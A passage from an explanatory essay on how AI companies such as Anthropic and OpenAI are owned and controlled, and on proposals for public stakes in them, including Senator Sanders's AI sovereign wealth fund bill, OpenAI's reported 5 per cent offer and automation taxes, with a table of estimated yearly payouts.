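The leading AI companies raise money from many investors but leave control with a few people. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company needs to sell shares to the American public, on 26 October. Only one of its five classes of common stock was for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Chief executive Dario Amodei and six others control 50.1 per cent of the votes through a single special share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Together with the employees, the founders can overrule the independent trust that helps choose the company's board (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

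A non-profit foundation owns 26 per cent of OpenAI and Microsoft owns 27 per cent, but only the foundation appoints the board, according to *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026). The founders of Google and Meta control those companies through shares with extra votes.

AI companies also rent much of their computing power. Anthropic's filing listed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, 2026). The machines belong mostly to a few very large firms. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other big American technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, 2026). Some suppliers also own part of the AI companies they supply. When Anthropic sold its shares in November, Google bought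 about $10 billion worth and the chip company Broadcom about $1 billion (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

Ordinary savers own part of this. Eight technology companies make up more than 40 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, the index of large American companies that many people's pensions track, so these savers share in the gains and would share in a crash. Stocks made up a record 33 per cent of American household wealth at the end of 2025, against about 27 per cent at the peak of the internet boom, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026).

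### Proposals for a public stake

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 to take half the stock of the largest American AI companies through a single tax. Fortune (2026) reports that it would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. The stock would go into a sovereign wealth fund, which his Senate office describes in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block decisions it judged harmful. The fund would pay every American more than $1,000 a year.

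OpenAI has suggested a much smaller stake. Its April 2026 policy paper called for a public wealth fund, and The Decoder quotes the company's admission that the gains from AI could concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI". In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5 per cent of its shares, worth $42.6 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). According to Quartz (2026), other large AI companies would each contribute 5 per cent to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil money. None of those companies had agreed.

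The table assumes that each fund pays out 5 per cent a year to 340 million people.

| | Value of the fund | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $6 |
| 5% of every company in Sanders's bill | $700 billion | $103 |
| 50% of every company in Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | $1,029 |

Even the largest payment would not replace a wage, though it could grow if the companies did. Paying it would take $350 billion a year in cash. If the companies paid their other shareholders at the same rate, they would have to pay out $700 billion in total, so the fund might have to sell shares instead. Sanders's office says that if share prices fell, the companies would bear the losses and not the government. The government's budget would not take the loss, but the public's half of the shares would lose value like everyone else's.

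Sanders argues that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share in the wealth and have a say in how companies use it. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the plan would give the state control over AI companies and a reason never to let them fail. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies might also challenge the bill in court as unconstitutional. Investors who have lost half their shares may hesitate to finance the next company. Meidner's 35-year transfer would have spread this problem out but not removed it.

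Voluntary stakes avoid the legal fight but create the same conflict of interest. Axios points out in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) that if the government owned part of OpenAI, it would have a financial interest in its own decision whether to limit the release of a model. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want such a stake as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. The Trump administration has already taken stakes in more than a dozen companies, according to the American Action Forum, and Fortune (2026) found that these stakes have little of the oversight that Congress required when the government bought shares in the 2008 financial crisis. A fund that held non-voting shares independently of the regulators would reduce the conflict, but it would also give up the control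 that Sanders wants.

Other governments have invested in AI to build up national industries. Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to support domestic start-ups and rely less on foreign AI. Analysts expect the world to invest more than $1 trillion in AI that year, more than a thousand times as much. China's state-backed funds have invested for more than a decade and often get a say in companies' decisions. Such funds may help a country keep an AI industry, but they do not by themselves give citizens any of the income.

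A tax could raise money without changing ownership. OpenAI's paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), mentions possible "taxes related to automated labor". Governments now collect much of their revenue from wages, so they will need another source if wages shrink. Payroll taxes also already make a worker more expensive than a program that costs the same before tax. But it is hard to decide what counts as automated labour. A firm that buys software to answer customers may dismiss ten clerks, while a new firm using the same software never hires them. Taxing only the first firm would protect old jobs and favour new firms. A higher tax on profits avoids that problem, but companies can shift profits abroad, and the tax would not discourage the excessive automation that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe.
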